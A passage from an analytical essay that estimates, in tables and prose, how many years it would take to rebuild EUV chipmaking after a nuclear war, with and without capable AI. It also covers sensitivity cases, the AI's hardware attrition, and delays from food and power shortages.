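| Stage | Order | People alone | With capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore general precision industry | First | 5–15 | 4–12 |
| Build a working EUV machine | Next | 10–25 | 6–15 |
| Build a fab and restore its materials | At the same time as the EUV machine | 4–8 | 3.2–6.4 |
| Develop the process and reach a usable yield | After both | 3–8 | 1.8–4.8 |
| Make and package the first processors | Last | 0.5–1 | 0.5–1 |
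| Total | | 18.5–49 | 12.3–32.8 |

Precision industry here means the makers of machine tools, vacuum pumps, lasers and measuring instruments. Countries the war spared might already have much of it, which would make the lower figure more likely.

The time estimate for the EUV machine has the widest range because it depends heavily on whether any of Zeiss's opticians and instruments survive. The new fab does not affect the total, since even if it took eight years, it would be ready before the earliest an EUV machine could be finished.

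### The assumptions that matter most

The extent of the damage affects the length of the rebuild more than help from AI does. Without AI, people could restart a cut-off fab in seven years at worst, but rebuilding a destroyed industry would take at least twelve years even with AI. The table shows how the totals, in years, change when one other assumption changes.

| Case | Change | Old total | New total |
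|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off, people alone | Ships bring everything missing within six months | 2.5–7 | 2–3.5 |
| Unstaffed, people alone | Survivors bring together a tenth of the experts | 8.5–19 | 4.5–12 |
| Destroyed, people alone | Older processors, made with surviving DUV machines, are good enough | 18.5–49 | 12.5–32 |
| Destroyed, with AI | The AI's thinking takes no time at all | 12.3–32.8 | 10.8–28.8 |
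| Destroyed, with AI | Robots halve the time for physical work | 12.3–32.8 | 7.2–18.9 |

In the cut-off case, renewed shipping would help more than AI. In the unstaffed case, finding a tenth of the experts would help somewhat more than AI, because those experts could start teaching at once.

Making do with older processors removes 10 to 25 years of work on the EUV machine but shortens the rebuild by only 6 to 17 years, because building the new fab is then on the critical path. Using AI would save about as much time. Doing both would reduce the total to between 9.5 and 24 years.

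AI that thought infinitely fast would save only 1.5 to 4 years more than AI that thought at five times human speed, while robots that halved the physical work would save 5 to 14 years. A rapid recovery in the destroyed case would therefore require many capable robots as well as capable AI.

The AI would also have to keep running throughout the rebuild. If 9% of its processors failed each year, about a third would be left after 12 years and 5% after 33, so the AI would have the least computing power in the final stages.

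### Food and power first

All three timelines leave out the wait before a government commits to rebuilding chip manufacturing. Blouin and colleagues estimate that a war between the United States and Russia would cut each country's industrial output by about 58%. Food could be even more urgent. Gizmodo's *Nuclear Winter Would Be Even Worse Than We Thought* describes simulations at Pennsylvania State University in which the worst nuclear winter cuts the world's yearly maize harvest by up to 87%.

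ScienceAlert's *A Nuclear Winter Could Destroy Much of the World's Food Supply* reports that harvests would recover sooner in the Southern Hemisphere and near the equator. Nearly all leading-edge chipmaking is farther north, so the countries best able to support a new chip industry would have the least experience with it.

Survivors might still start early. Ten thousand builders are a tiny part of a large country's workforce, and a government that wanted radios, power controls and computers might see chips as part of restoring power. But the fab's suppliers in other countries would have to make the same choice.

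Survivors might put off making leading-edge chips until food and power were secure. As a rough guess, the chance of this is 50% in the cut-off case, with a delay of one to three years; 70% in the unstaffed case, with a delay of two to five years; and 90% in the destroyed case, with a delay of three to ten years. Allowing for the chance of no delay, this would add an average of about one year, two and a half years and six years in the three cases, in that order. AI could shorten the delay by helping to restore farms and power stations, but it would compete with them for electricity.

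Waiting could do more damage than these averages imply. A cut-off fab that went three years without food for its staff or power for its machines would be close to the unstaffed case, and its expected recovery time would have grown by much more than three years.
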